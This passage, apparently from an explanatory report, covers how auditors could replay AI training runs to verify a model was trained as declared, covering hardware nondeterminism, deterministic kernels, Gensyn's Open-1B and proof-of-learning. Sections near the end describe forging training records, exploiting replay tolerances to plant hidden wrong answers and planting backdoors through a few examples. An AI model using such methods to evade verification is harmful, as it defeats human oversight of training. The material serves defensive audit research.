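| GPU type | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Order of the data | 133.2 | 5.3 |

The distances are square roots of summed squared differences, averaged over ten pairs of models. Changing the GPU moved the weights less than a hundredth as far as changing the data order did, but it moved the outputs about a twentieth as far. A small difference in weights can therefore accompany a relatively larger difference in outputs.

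Hardware noise can have nearly as much effect as changing the seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) found that language models pretrained repeatedly from the same seed agreed on which prompts to refuse barely more than models pretrained from different seeds. These were complete pretraining runs from random weights, so small differences could grow during the sensitive early phase and for a long time afterwards.

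The overall loss usually differs little between runs. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reports two runs of a small GPT-2 on different machines, with different numbers of GPUs and slightly different batch sizes. After 2,000 steps their losses were 3.8525 and 3.8560, less than 0.1 percent apart.

A model's individual answers can change much more than its overall score. Ma and colleagues also used the faulty machines to fine-tune a language model on multiple-choice questions. The model fine-tuned on one faulty machine got 38.2 percent of a set of maths questions right, and the model fine-tuned on a healthy machine got 37.2 percent, but the two gave different answers to 36.6 percent of the questions. This was a smaller effect than that of shuffling the data differently on a healthy machine, which changed 56.8 percent of the answers. In a rarer case,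 a fault caused a jump in the loss near the end of fine-tuning, and the model's accuracy on another test fell to zero.

A matching loss curve is poor evidence that a replay has reproduced a model, because many different models have nearly the same loss, including some that would answer a safety auditor's questions differently.

### What a developer can record, remove or only detect

The causes fall into three groups, according to what a developer can do about them.

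| Response | Causes |
| --- | --- |
| Record | GPU type, software versions and kernels; number of GPUs and order of the gradient sums; order of the data; restarts and missing groups of GPUs |
| Remove | Atomic additions; autotuning; different handling of multiply-add and of subnormal numbers; random generators that depend on the hardware |
| Only detect | Silent data corruption |

Some causes, such as GPU type, could go in more than one row. Recording the GPU type helps only an auditor who can get the same GPUs. For other auditors, the developer has to either remove the effect of the hardware, such as by using software that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU, or record extra information about how individual results were rounded.

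It makes more sense to avoid atomic additions than to log the order of every one. Logging them is possible in principle, much as Lineage Stash logs the order in which a process handled its inputs, but a training step has far too many additions for that to be practical.

Removing the other causes of variation also makes silent corruption detectable. To find faulty servers, Salpekar and colleagues ran the same training steps on many servers, with the same data and deterministic settings, and compared the resulting checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differed from the rest was suspect. With atomic additions switched on, healthy servers could also have produced different checkpoints, so a mismatch would not have singled out a faulty one.

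## Methods that make a replay match exactly

If an auditor's re-run rounds every sum as the original run did, it ends with the same weights, to the last bit. Engineers have four ways to do this: fix the order of the additions, record how the original hardware rounded, imitate that hardware in software, or use arithmetic whose results don't depend on the order. Fixing the order is the most common.

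### Fixing the order of the additions

FlashAttention-3, a recent version of the attention program whose gradients vary between runs by default, also has a deterministic mode, in which each processing unit waits its turn to add to the shared total. Qiang and colleagues ran the same backward pass (the part of a training step that computes gradients) ten times in this mode and got identical gradients every time. The mode reduced the throughput of attention's backward pass by up to 37.9 percent, because units sat idle while they waited.

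Their system, DASH, avoids much of this waiting by changing when each unit does which piece of work. Suppose a GPU has four units and a passage of text has four blocks. Each unit holds one block and compares it with all four in turn. After each comparison, it adds a contribution to the gradient of the block it has just compared with. If every unit starts with block 1, unit 4 can't add anything until the other three have finished adding. DASH starts each unit at a different block:

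| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 1 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
| Unit 2 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 1 |
| Unit 3 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 1 | Block 2 |
| Unit 4 | Block 4 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |

No two units add to the same block in the same turn, so none has to wait. Each block still receives its contributions in a fixed order, which for block 1 is units 1, 4, 3 and 2.

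Most language models relate each word only to earlier words, so unit 1 has to process all four blocks while unit 4 processes only block 4. If the units must add to block 4 in numerical order and unit 1 reaches that block last, unit 4 waits through almost the whole computation to add its only contribution. DASH has a schedule for this case that processes the blocks in reverse order, so every unit starts with block 4 and unit 4 is soon free for other work.

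Each layer of a model repeats this computation for many attention heads, which use different weights. If a comparison takes time c, an addition takes time r and there are n units, the reversed schedule lowers the time per head from about n(c + r) to about (n + 1)(c + r)/2. With four units, the time falls from 4(c + r) to 2.5(c + r), and with many units it nearly halves.

The gain on real GPUs was smaller, because signals between units take time and the more complicated schedules can run out of fast storage. DASH's schedules ran up to 1.28 times as fast as the existing deterministic mode. If the largest loss and the largest gain occurred in the same setting, throughput would rise from 62 percent of the non-deterministic speed to about 80 percent. Attention is only part of a layer's work, so the forward and backward passes of a complete layer ran about 5 percent faster on average. Qiang and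 colleagues report a similar gain in their own training on thousands of GPUs.

Units can also avoid waiting if each has its own memory to write to. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this method. Each unit accumulates its attention gradients in a separate buffer, and the program then adds up the buffers in a fixed order. The separate buffers require extra memory. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix library, cuBLAS, with its own. It describes the overall slowdown from its deterministic kernels as minimal.

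Other measurements suggest that fixing the order of additions can add little running time. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, list a reported overhead of 2 percent for deterministic training in Megatron Core, a widely used training framework. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, changed a compiler so that it always adds numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. Of the 27 kernels they tested, 19 ran within 10 percent of their speed when the order was unrestricted, and some ran faster. They also wrote a checker that can prove two compiled kernels give the same bits, so an autotuner can keep looking for the fastest kernel without changing the result.

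Doing operations in the same order doesn't guarantee the same bits on a different chip, because tensor cores on different chips can round intermediate results differently. *ReproFuse*, the method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, avoids this by using standard multiply-add instructions, and its linear layers gave identical outputs on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. That test covered only inference (running a finished model). Open-1B's developers made a complete pretraining run reproducible on different hardware, but Rhyner and colleagues list its runtime as 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary training.

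### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the developer could instead tell the auditor how its hardware rounded. In their method, both parties compute in FP64, a 64-bit format with about 16 significant digits, and round each layer's output to FP32. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits of the FP64 numbers, so rounding to FP32 usually removes them.

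Rounding doesn't remove the differences between two GPUs' results when the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose, for simplicity, that both parties round to whole numbers. The developer's GPU gives 2.4999, which rounds to 2, and the auditor's gives 2.5001, which rounds to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the developer writes "down" in a log, and the auditor rounds down to 2 as well.

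The auditor shouldn't copy every rounding direction, though. If the developer's GPU gives 3.0001 and the auditor's gives 2.9999, both normally round to 3, but the developer rounds down to get there, and an auditor who copied that direction would get 2. The developer therefore logs a direction only when the result is far enough from its rounded value, and logs "ignore" otherwise. The threshold for that distance has to be low enough to cover every case in which two GPUs' results could round to different values, but high enough that the auditor never copies a direction in a case like 3.0001.

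With this method, the image classifier (ResNet-50) and the fine-tuned GPT-2 from the previous section matched exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. Rounding without a log didn't stop the runs from diverging. With the unoptimised prototype, training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the replay took the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per step. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step on average, but the developer has to provide every entry because nobody knows in advance which ones the auditor will need. When both parties rounded more coarsely by discarding a few more bits, the auditor needed no corrections in these tests.

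Logs for a large model would be enormous. Each GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the log took up about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens would produce 39 petabytes, and a larger model would produce more per token. The developer might not have to store all this if its own GPUs are deterministic, because it could re-run only the stretch the auditor chose and write the log then.

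The higher precision is harder to avoid. Developers of large models save time and memory by training in formats of 16 bits or fewer, but this method requires training in a longer format than the final model's. Srivastava and colleagues also left training on many GPUs to future work, so their results don't show that the method can handle sums across a cluster.

A dishonest developer who knew which GPU the auditor had could misuse the log by finding results close to a rounding boundary on both machines and choosing which way to round each one. With 20 such results in a step, the developer could choose among about a million versions of that step, and the auditor would follow whichever one the developer logged. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a limited danger, because the developer still has to use the agreed data and settings, and rounding changes the weights far less than a different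 data order does. This makes it unlikely that a developer could use the log to plant a particular behaviour, but the researchers haven't ruled it out.

### Imitating the original hardware

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a method that leaves the developer's software unchanged. The developer records its configuration, and the auditor reproduces the rounding that this configuration produces. Cankaya demonstrated the method for inference, not for training.

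The record contains the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the developer split the model across GPUs, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together in each pass. Most of this stays the same for long periods. The number of requests changes constantly, but recording it takes only one integer per pass.

With this record, the auditor doesn't need exactly the same product. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 gave identical results because they share a tensor core design. The older A100 gave different results.

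For auditors without a suitable GPU, Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors. It works in four steps:

1. It looks up which kernel cuBLAS chooses for each matrix shape, using a catalogue compiled once for each type of GPU.
2. It adds up the products in that kernel's order.
3. Within each small group of products, it copies the tensor core's arithmetic: it lines the products up with the largest one, cuts off the digits that fall outside a fixed window (26 bits wide on an A100), adds what is left, and cuts the total to FP32.
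4. For functions such as exponentials, which GPUs approximate in their own way, it uses tables of the chip's actual outputs. One of these tables takes up 4 gigabytes.

The emulator matched all of the about 71 million intermediate values in an attention block and a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter language model on an A100. It failed only for very short texts on an H100, where cuBLAS sometimes selected a proprietary kernel whose order of additions Cankaya hadn't worked out. More than a third of the values in one matrix product then differed.

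Emulation is slow, but an auditor can check a small random sample. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with emulation. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token. If emulation worked equally well for training, one step on 4.7 million tokens would take one processor about 20 days, and 100 steps would take 200 processors ten days.

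Reproducing the order of additions might work less well for the backward pass and the exchange of gradients, which can use atomic additions whose order can't be worked out from the configuration. A developer would first have to switch to deterministic kernels. The auditor would then have to know the order of additions in all of them, including those in closed libraries.

Yang and colleagues worked out where cuBLAS, a closed library, divides each sum and how it combines the pieces by running experiments on it. They wrote their own kernels, which matched it bit for bit on three recent NVIDIA GPUs, except in cases affected by a bug they had found in cuBLAS. Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic in training, so this removes much of the obstacle that closed libraries pose on NVIDIA hardware.

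### Arithmetic in which the order makes no difference

In the previous section's example, rounding made the total of 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 depend on the order in which they were added. Counted in ten-millionths, these numbers are the integers 100,200,000, 131,628,132 and 2,000,000. They add up to 233,828,132 in any order, because adding integers involves no rounding.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) applies this to language models. Karim's program converts the weights to integers once, adds in a format large enough to hold every total, and rescales results by fixed rules. A small language model gave the same outputs, checked by hash, on ARM and x86 processors. A 106-billion-parameter model gave exactly the same answer when split across three machines as it did on one.

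Karim claims no speed advantage over floating-point arithmetic. The program also cannot replay a run that used floating-point numbers, because the integer version of a model is slightly different. In one test, the most likely next token differed between the two versions at 3 of 512 positions. The developer would have to train in integers from the start. *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a way to do this for image models, with integers in the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates, though its purpose is to save memory, not to allow replay.

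CertiSum makes sums exact in language-model training while still using floating-point hardware. It uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. Each number is that scale multiplied by 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Such short formats make training cheaper but harder to replay. Rhyner and colleagues found that splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predictions in MXFP4 as in a common 16-bit format.

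But short numbers are also easier to add exactly. If the scale is 1, the product of any two numbers is a whole number of quarters. For example, 1.5 × 3 is 18 quarters and 0.5 × 6 is 12 quarters. FP32 can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. As long as the products, ignoring their signs, add up to less than that many quarters, the GPU never has to round, so adding them in any order gives the same result. The largest possible product is 144 quarters, so a sum would need more than 116,000 products to reach the limit. Sums reach it sooner if the scales vary widely, because the smallest scale sets the unit.

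CertiSum calculates a quick upper bound for each sum. If the bound is below the limit, it keeps the GPU's ordinary result; otherwise it recomputes the sum exactly. For attention and most of the weight gradients, where the check would rarely succeed, it skips the check and uses exact arithmetic.

Rhyner and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters for 200 steps on AMD GPUs and again on NVIDIA GPUs, and the two runs matched bit for bit. The result stayed the same when they divided the work differently among the AMD GPUs. For the larger batches they tested, steps took 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer than in ordinary MXFP4 training but were faster than in 16-bit training.

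This is the best evidence so far that an auditor could replay training on another vendor's hardware with acceptable overhead. Two hundred steps is a tiny part of a real run, but Open-1B's checkpoints are only 100 steps apart, and an auditor who restarts from one checkpoint needs an exact match only until the next. However, the developer must have used CertiSum in the original run.

### How developers already use deterministic training

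Developers have used replay in their largest runs for years, mainly to find faulty hardware. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes "fully deterministic infrastructure" and the use of replay to identify chips that computed wrong values.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training system that immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. Google replayed about 0.25 percent of steps this way, and 6 percent of those replays revealed real hardware corruption, or about 3 in every 20,000 training steps. Finding a faulty machine took a few minutes, whereas in earlier runs it could take many hours.

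DeepSeek also values exact replay because engineers can repeat the same steps and look for the cause if the loss suddenly jumps. Another of its aims was bit-for-bit identical results across pretraining, post-training and inference. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another trains on them. If the two round differently, the model learns from answers that a slightly different model produced.

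Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry. However, it usually isn't the default in the software. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* lists several operations that vary between runs unless the user changes the settings, and Huawei also leaves deterministic gradient exchange off by default.

### Keeping everything fixed at once

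A serious objection to exact replay is that the training framework, the mathematical libraries, the exchange of gradients, the autotuner, every custom kernel and the data pipeline all have to be deterministic. A single exception is enough to spoil the match. Some of this code belongs to vendors who don't publish it. Any update can change the bits, so a developer would have to freeze its software or keep retesting it. This burden would fall on honest and dishonest developers alike, which would give all of them a reason to train on hardware that nobody audits.

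Good evidence supports the practical part of this objection. To make even a small reinforcement learning example reproducible, vLLM's *Reproducibility* tells users to uninstall FlashAttention-3, turn on deterministic modes in two programs, and set three more variables. Yang and colleagues point out that PyTorch, the most common training framework, guarantees determinism only within one release on one platform. They add that a new GPU driver can change the results of an unchanged program, because the driver sometimes does the final translation into machine code. Cankaya found that one update of NVIDIA's software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, while a later one left them unchanged.

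Determinism seems practical for large training runs, since Google and DeepSeek have both built it into their systems. Developers can test for it by running the same steps twice and comparing the results. They can also update their software during a run if they keep the old versions and record when they switched, because an auditor who replays from step 5,000 to step 5,100 needs the versions used during those steps.

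The overhead is also falling, at least for inference. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), kernels that give the same answer whatever other requests share the batch originally reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent, and later work cut that loss to about 34 percent. *Detent* (2026) reports close to normal speed, both for inference and for training that matches inference bit for bit. Developers who want these properties for debugging and reinforcement learning would already be accepting much of the overhead of an exact replay.

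Google repeats a training step minutes after it first ran, on its own chips and with the same software still loaded. An outside auditor, however, might arrive a year later, after the developer has replaced its GPUs and drivers. Archiving the software is easy, but keeping a cluster of old GPUs is expensive, and emulating them has worked only for inference. Unless the developer trained with something like CertiSum, the auditor's best chance of an exact match is to replay parts of the run while the original hardware is still in use.

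## Open-1B, a model trained so that anyone can replay it

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, along with the materials for replaying its pretraining on other people's hardware. Most open models don't offer this. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build fully open search agents, repeating a training run with the same data, code, settings and seed will likely give different weights because of "unavoidable differences" in hardware and software. Open-1B suggests that a developer can avoid those differences, at least for a small model and at a much lower speed.

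Gensyn has a commercial reason to show that replay works. Its paper *Verde* explains that the company is building a market where anyone can rent out computing power, from data centres to MacBooks, and that this market needs a way to check the work of untrusted suppliers. RepOps, the software library behind Open-1B, comes from that project. The cost figures for Open-1B are easier to believe because they are unfavourable to Gensyn.

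### The same bits on every chip

RepOps is a library of mathematical operations that return the same bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. Where these chips normally behave differently, RepOps picks one convention and imposes it on all of them, as *OPEN-1B* explains:

- It adds up every sum in one fixed order, even on chips that would be faster with another order.
- It always computes a × b + c in two steps, without the fused instruction.
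- It replaces subnormal numbers with zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs do.
- It computes the i-th random number directly from the seed and i. A GPU that generates a million numbers at once therefore gets the same ones as a laptop that generates them one at a time.

Even taking an average can give different results on different hardware. A CPU divides by 3, while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded value of 1/3. With three significant digits, 2 ÷ 3 gives 0.667, but 2 × 0.333 gives 0.666. When averaging gradients, Gensyn's software always multiplies by a fraction, such as 1/3, that it computes in advance.

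Most of Open-1B's matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers, so the order of their additions makes no difference anyway.

### One stream of data for any cluster

An auditor also has to feed the model the same text in the same order. Open-1B's training data form a single numbered sequence of windows, each containing 4,096 tokens plus the token that follows. Random number generators determine which source (web pages, code, mathematics and so on) supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source, and the order of the documents within each file. The program then joins the documents and cuts the text into windows.

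The text in each batch doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R. If two GPUs share a batch of eight windows, GPU 0 gets windows 0, 2, 4 and 6, and GPU 1 gets the others. With four GPUs, GPU 0 gets only windows 0 and 4. The batch contains windows 0 to 7 in both cases, so an auditor with fewer GPUs than the original run still trains on the same text.

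Small details can break replay. The seed for each source's file order includes a hash of the source's name. Python's built-in hash function can return a different value for the same name each time a program starts, so Gensyn used SHA-256 instead.

Training Open-1B used 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. For most of the run, each GPU processed four windows at a time, six times per step, so each step covered 1,152 windows, or about 4.72 million tokens. The first 4 billion tokens used smaller batches, and the last 40 billion used batches twice as large. The whole run processed 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps.

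### Replaying 48 GPUs on one

The 48 GPUs were split across six machines, eight to each. Clusters like this usually exchange and add up gradients through NCCL, an NVIDIA library in which the order of the additions depends on the cluster's layout. Gensyn found that a single device adding up the same gradients could get within about one part in 100 billion of NCCL's result but couldn't match it exactly.

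Gensyn therefore wrote its own exchange. Each GPU in a machine is responsible for one eighth of the gradient. The GPUs first send one another the pieces they need without adding anything, and each then adds its eight pieces in numerical order. The machines combine their totals in pairs:

((m₁ + m₂) + (m₃ + m₄)) + (m₅ + m₆)

To replay a step, a single device does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It starts from the weights and optimizer state before the step.
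2. It computes the gradients for the first GPU's six small batches and adds them up.
3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in that machine, adding each result to a running total, and then takes the average.
4. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the six results in the cluster's pairing order.
5. It averages again, applies the optimizer, and compares a hash of the result with the published one.

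The device doesn't have to keep all six machines' gradients until the end. It adds the first and second as soon as both are ready. The third has to wait for the fourth, and the device then adds their sum to the sum of the first two. Waiting gradients can be stored on disk, so only the two being added have to be in memory.

The data stream is the same for any cluster, but the order of these additions varies with the cluster. An auditor therefore still needs to know how many machines and GPUs the developer used at each step.

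During the original run, the cluster hashed its data, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step. If a replay diverges, an auditor can use these hashes to find the first step that differs, without waiting for the next checkpoint. The training program skipped ten weight updates under a rule that drops five whenever the gradient is abnormally large. A replay can follow the same rule because it is part of the training procedure.

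### What it cost to train this way

Gensyn compared its software with PyTorch on the same model, data and GPUs. These are the speeds in tokens per second, without hashing:

| Software | 8 GPUs | 48 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, as in Open-1B | 42,100 | 217,500 |

Open-1B's software, RepOps, was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed partly because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch more. With both programs in 16-bit arithmetic, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on one machine, so the switch to 8-bit numbers hides some of the slowdown caused by reproducibility.

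These figures also leave out hashing, which took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step. With hashing on, as it was in the real run, six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second. PyTorch processed 6.7 times as many. Gensyn expects to remove nearly all of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

The GPUs did useful arithmetic at about 5 percent of their theoretical peak, compared with 27 percent for PyTorch on the same six machines. Training took 27.8 days, which failures and other engineering problems stretched over 29.5 days. At PyTorch's speed, training would have taken about four days on the same GPUs.

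Open-1B is probably also slightly worse than it could have been. After 400 billion tokens, its loss differed by about 0.2 nats from the 16-bit PyTorch version's (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If Open-1B had the higher loss, as one would expect, it typically assigned about 18 percent less probability to the correct next token. The likely cause is the 8-bit arithmetic, since adding numbers in a fixed order shouldn't make a model worse. But Gensyn chose 8-bit arithmetic because reproducible training in 16 bits would have been about 1.6 times slower, so the difference in loss is an indirect result of making the training reproducible.

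### What an audit would cost

*OPEN-1B* reports that eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens per second in training, so one would process about 5,260. At that rate, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a step of 4.72 million tokens. The paper gives no running times for an audit, so this is an estimate.

A step is quickest to check when it comes straight after a checkpoint. To check step 5,050, for example, an auditor has to start from the checkpoint at step 5,000 and replay 50 steps, because Gensyn published only a hash of the state after step 5,049. That takes about 12.5 hours. Checking the last step before the next checkpoint takes about 25 hours, or about 50 hours near the end of the run, where the batches are twice as large. The auditor also checks all the earlier steps since the checkpoint along the way.

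Publishing every state would avoid the wait but take far more storage. A checkpoint with its optimizer state should take about 16 gigabytes, so one every 100 steps comes to about 13 terabytes, and one every step would come to 1.3 petabytes.

| What the auditor replays | Estimated time on one H100 |
| --- | --- |
| One step straight after a checkpoint | 15 minutes |
| 100 steps, from one checkpoint to the next | 25 hours |
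| The whole run | 2.4 years |

The checkpoints divide the run into about 810 stretches, which different auditors can replay at the same time. With 810 H100s, they could finish in about two days. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the audit would cost about $63,000, which a regulator could easily afford. Gensyn's audit software also runs on Apple computers and ordinary processors, but these would probably take much longer.

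### How far the certainty goes

*OPEN-1B* claims that a single final hash "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". A hash can't prove this by itself, because somebody has to repeat the computation. But if auditors replayed every step from the random starting weights to the final model, and every step matched, the evidence would be very strong. The published data and code would be enough to produce the released weights, without any undisclosed data. Since the weights are public, anyone could also confirm that the record belongs to the released model.

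*OPEN-1B* reports no such audit, by outsiders or by Gensyn, and doesn't say how many steps anyone has replayed. The checks it describes took place during training. The run had seven segments. After each restart from a checkpoint, the cluster repeated some steps, so Gensyn could compare the new hashes with the old ones. This comparison is good evidence of determinism on one cluster, but it doesn't test whether a different kind of chip gives the same result.

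Gensyn wants many independent auditors to replay a few steps each. They would have to trust one another's reports, since an auditor can claim a match without running anything. If two auditors disagree, a third can replay the disputed stretch, but nobody will notice a problem in a stretch that no honest auditor has replayed. *OPEN-1B* points out that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Replaying only some of the steps can therefore miss a backdoor, though it may still give a good chance of catching a cheat.

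RepOps is a bigger problem for the claim of certainty because it is proprietary. The auditor uses the same library as the developer, so a flaw in it would affect both runs the same way. Gensyn had a flaw like this in an earlier training run, when its 8-bit attention code set part of the gradient to zero. The team investigated only because the overall gradient was slowly growing. A replay with the same code would have reproduced the zeros and matched perfectly. An auditor could catch an error this large by computing the gradients for one step in ordinary PyTorch and checking that they roughly agree. Ruling out subtler flaws would take an independent version of RepOps, or at least access to its source code.

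Auditors also depend on Gensyn to keep old versions of its software available. Gensyn's documentation for REE, a tool that uses RepOps to make inference reproducible, describes an update that changed the exact output of one operation. Some records from before the update may fail verification unless the user goes back to the older version. An auditor of Open-1B could have the same problem with a later version of RepOps.

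A replay doesn't check the training data. Open-1B's data came from four public collections with 332 million documents, and Gensyn relied mostly on the filtering their makers had done. If somebody had planted a harmful document in one of them, every replay would include it and still match the original run. *OPEN-1B* goes too far in saying that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". An auditor who knows exactly which text went into a model still doesn't know what the model learned from it, and couldn't read all of it. Ortega, Decker and Boneville are more careful in *Introducing REE*, where they write of the records, called receipts, that Gensyn's inference tool produces, "A receipt is not a lie detector." A matching re-run shows which model and inputs produced an output, but not whether the model is correct.

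The published record also ends with pretraining. If somebody fine-tuned Open-1B into an assistant, auditors would need a new record to check what had changed.

### Replaying a much larger model

Open-1B is tiny by current standards, even among open models. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open run that trains a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them used for each token, on 18 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token times the number of tokens, so this run needs about 640 times as much compute as Open-1B. At the same efficiency, one H100 would take about 1,500 years to replay the whole run.

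A single H100 couldn't hold the model either. With the number formats that Open-1B used, the weights and optimizer state would take up about 5.4 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. An auditor would need at least 67 of them, or would have to keep moving pieces of the model to and from disk. Saving 810 checkpoints would take more than 4 petabytes.

Gensyn's gradient exchange would also need work. It took 1.13 times as long as NCCL's with two machines and 3.5 times as long with six. Part of the increase is because six is an awkward number for a method based on pairs. But the machines also send the entire gradient in every round of pairing, and a larger cluster needs more rounds.

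The slowdown in training is the most serious obstacle. At Open-1B's overhead, a run that normally takes three months would take more than a year, which no leading developer would accept. But most of this overhead seems avoidable, because several of the methods in the previous section slow training far less. RepOps is slow largely because it has to produce the same bits on everything from a data-centre GPU to a MacBook, and an audit of a frontier model wouldn't need to run on such a wide range of hardware. An auditor with the same type of GPU as the developer could do without RepOps and still use Open-1B's other ideas, including the data stream that doesn't depend on cluster size and the hash at every step.

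## Near matches and forged records

An auditor who can't reproduce a training run bit for bit might still accept a replay that nearly matches it. Researchers proposed this years before Gensyn trained Open-1B, and others soon found ways to forge records that would pass such a check. The dispute that followed is the best evidence on the third premise, that the record comes from the run that made the model.

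### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) wrote *Proof-of-Learning* with two uses in mind other than safety audits. The owner of a stolen model could prove they had trained it, and a company that paid others to do part of its training could check their work.

The developer keeps a training record with regular checkpoints and a hash of each batch's examples, then encrypts the record, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that a thief can't copy it and claim to have had it first. The auditor then works through these steps:

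1. Test whether the initial weights look like random numbers from the stated distribution. If training began from an existing model, ask for that model's record too.
2. In each pass through the data, pick the few stretches between checkpoints in which the weights moved furthest.
3. Re-run those stretches from their starting checkpoints.
4. Accept a stretch if the distance between the replayed weights and the recorded ones is below a threshold.

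The replayed stretches of training have to be short because errors accumulate. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, and compared the replay error with the distance between two models trained from different random weights with the data in different orders. Replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.1 percent of that distance. Repeating the whole run gave 95.5 percent, even with the same initial weights and the same batches, and PyTorch's deterministic settings lowered this only to 56.9 percent. An auditor who compared only the final weights could hardly have told an honest repeat from an unrelated model.

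### Choosing a tolerance

A fixed distance is hard to interpret, because weights move much further in some stretches than in others. Choi and colleagues therefore divide the error by the distance that the weights travelled:

error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ( ½ · ( ‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖ ) )

Here W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, W₁ is the recorded checkpoint at its end, Ŵ is the set of weights at the end of the replay, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights.

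The one-weight model from the first section started at 1, and training on example A and then B took it to 2.12. Suppose an auditor repeats this on different hardware and gets 2.11 (a real rounding difference would be far smaller). The error is 0.01 divided by 1.115, or about 0.009. Now suppose the developer falsely states that B came first. A replay in that order ends at 2.04, so the error is 0.08 divided by 1.08, or about 0.074. With a tolerance of 0.02, the auditor accepts the accurate record and rejects the false one. With a tolerance of 0.005 the auditor rejects both, and with 0.1 the auditor accepts both.

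A real run may not have such a gap. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, proved that there is a smallest tolerance that accepts a given share of honest steps, and a largest one that accepts no more than a given share of false steps. If the largest is below the smallest, no tolerance meets both requirements. Both limits depend on the hardware, the software and the stage of training, and nobody has a precise model of the noise. The paper's eight authors included all seven researchers who had proposed proof-of-learning, so it was partly a criticism of their own threshold, which stayed the same throughout training.

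Researchers suggested scaling the tolerance to the size of the update, which also limits the angle between the replayed and recorded updates. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they couldn't prove that it would stop new ones.

Replaying longer stretches of training makes the dilemma worse, because honest replays drift further and the auditor has to accept larger differences. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how far this tolerance lets a dishonest fine-tuning provider manipulate a model. The provider added a hidden push towards chosen wrong answers to its updates, as strong as the distance check would allow. The table gives the share of targeted answers that changed.

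| Steps between checkpoints | 4-billion-parameter language model | Image classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% |

Su and colleagues used their own version of the distance check, so the original might perform somewhat better or worse. The trend is still a problem for audits, because developers want to save checkpoints rarely. Ordinary tests of the finished model wouldn't help much either. In a separate experiment without any check, a manipulated image classifier scored 93.06 percent, compared with 93.14 percent for one trained honestly, but it made all ten of the planted errors.

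Their own check compares gradients instead of weights. The auditor replays a stretch of training, then computes the gradient on the same batch at both the replayed and the recorded endpoint. A single distance can hide a large change to a few entries, so the auditor compares the full distribution of differences with the distribution from honest runs on ten types of GPU. With this check, none of the attacks succeeded at any spacing up to 2,000 steps. But the method doesn't cover tampering with the optimizer state, or deviations that don't visibly change the gradient.

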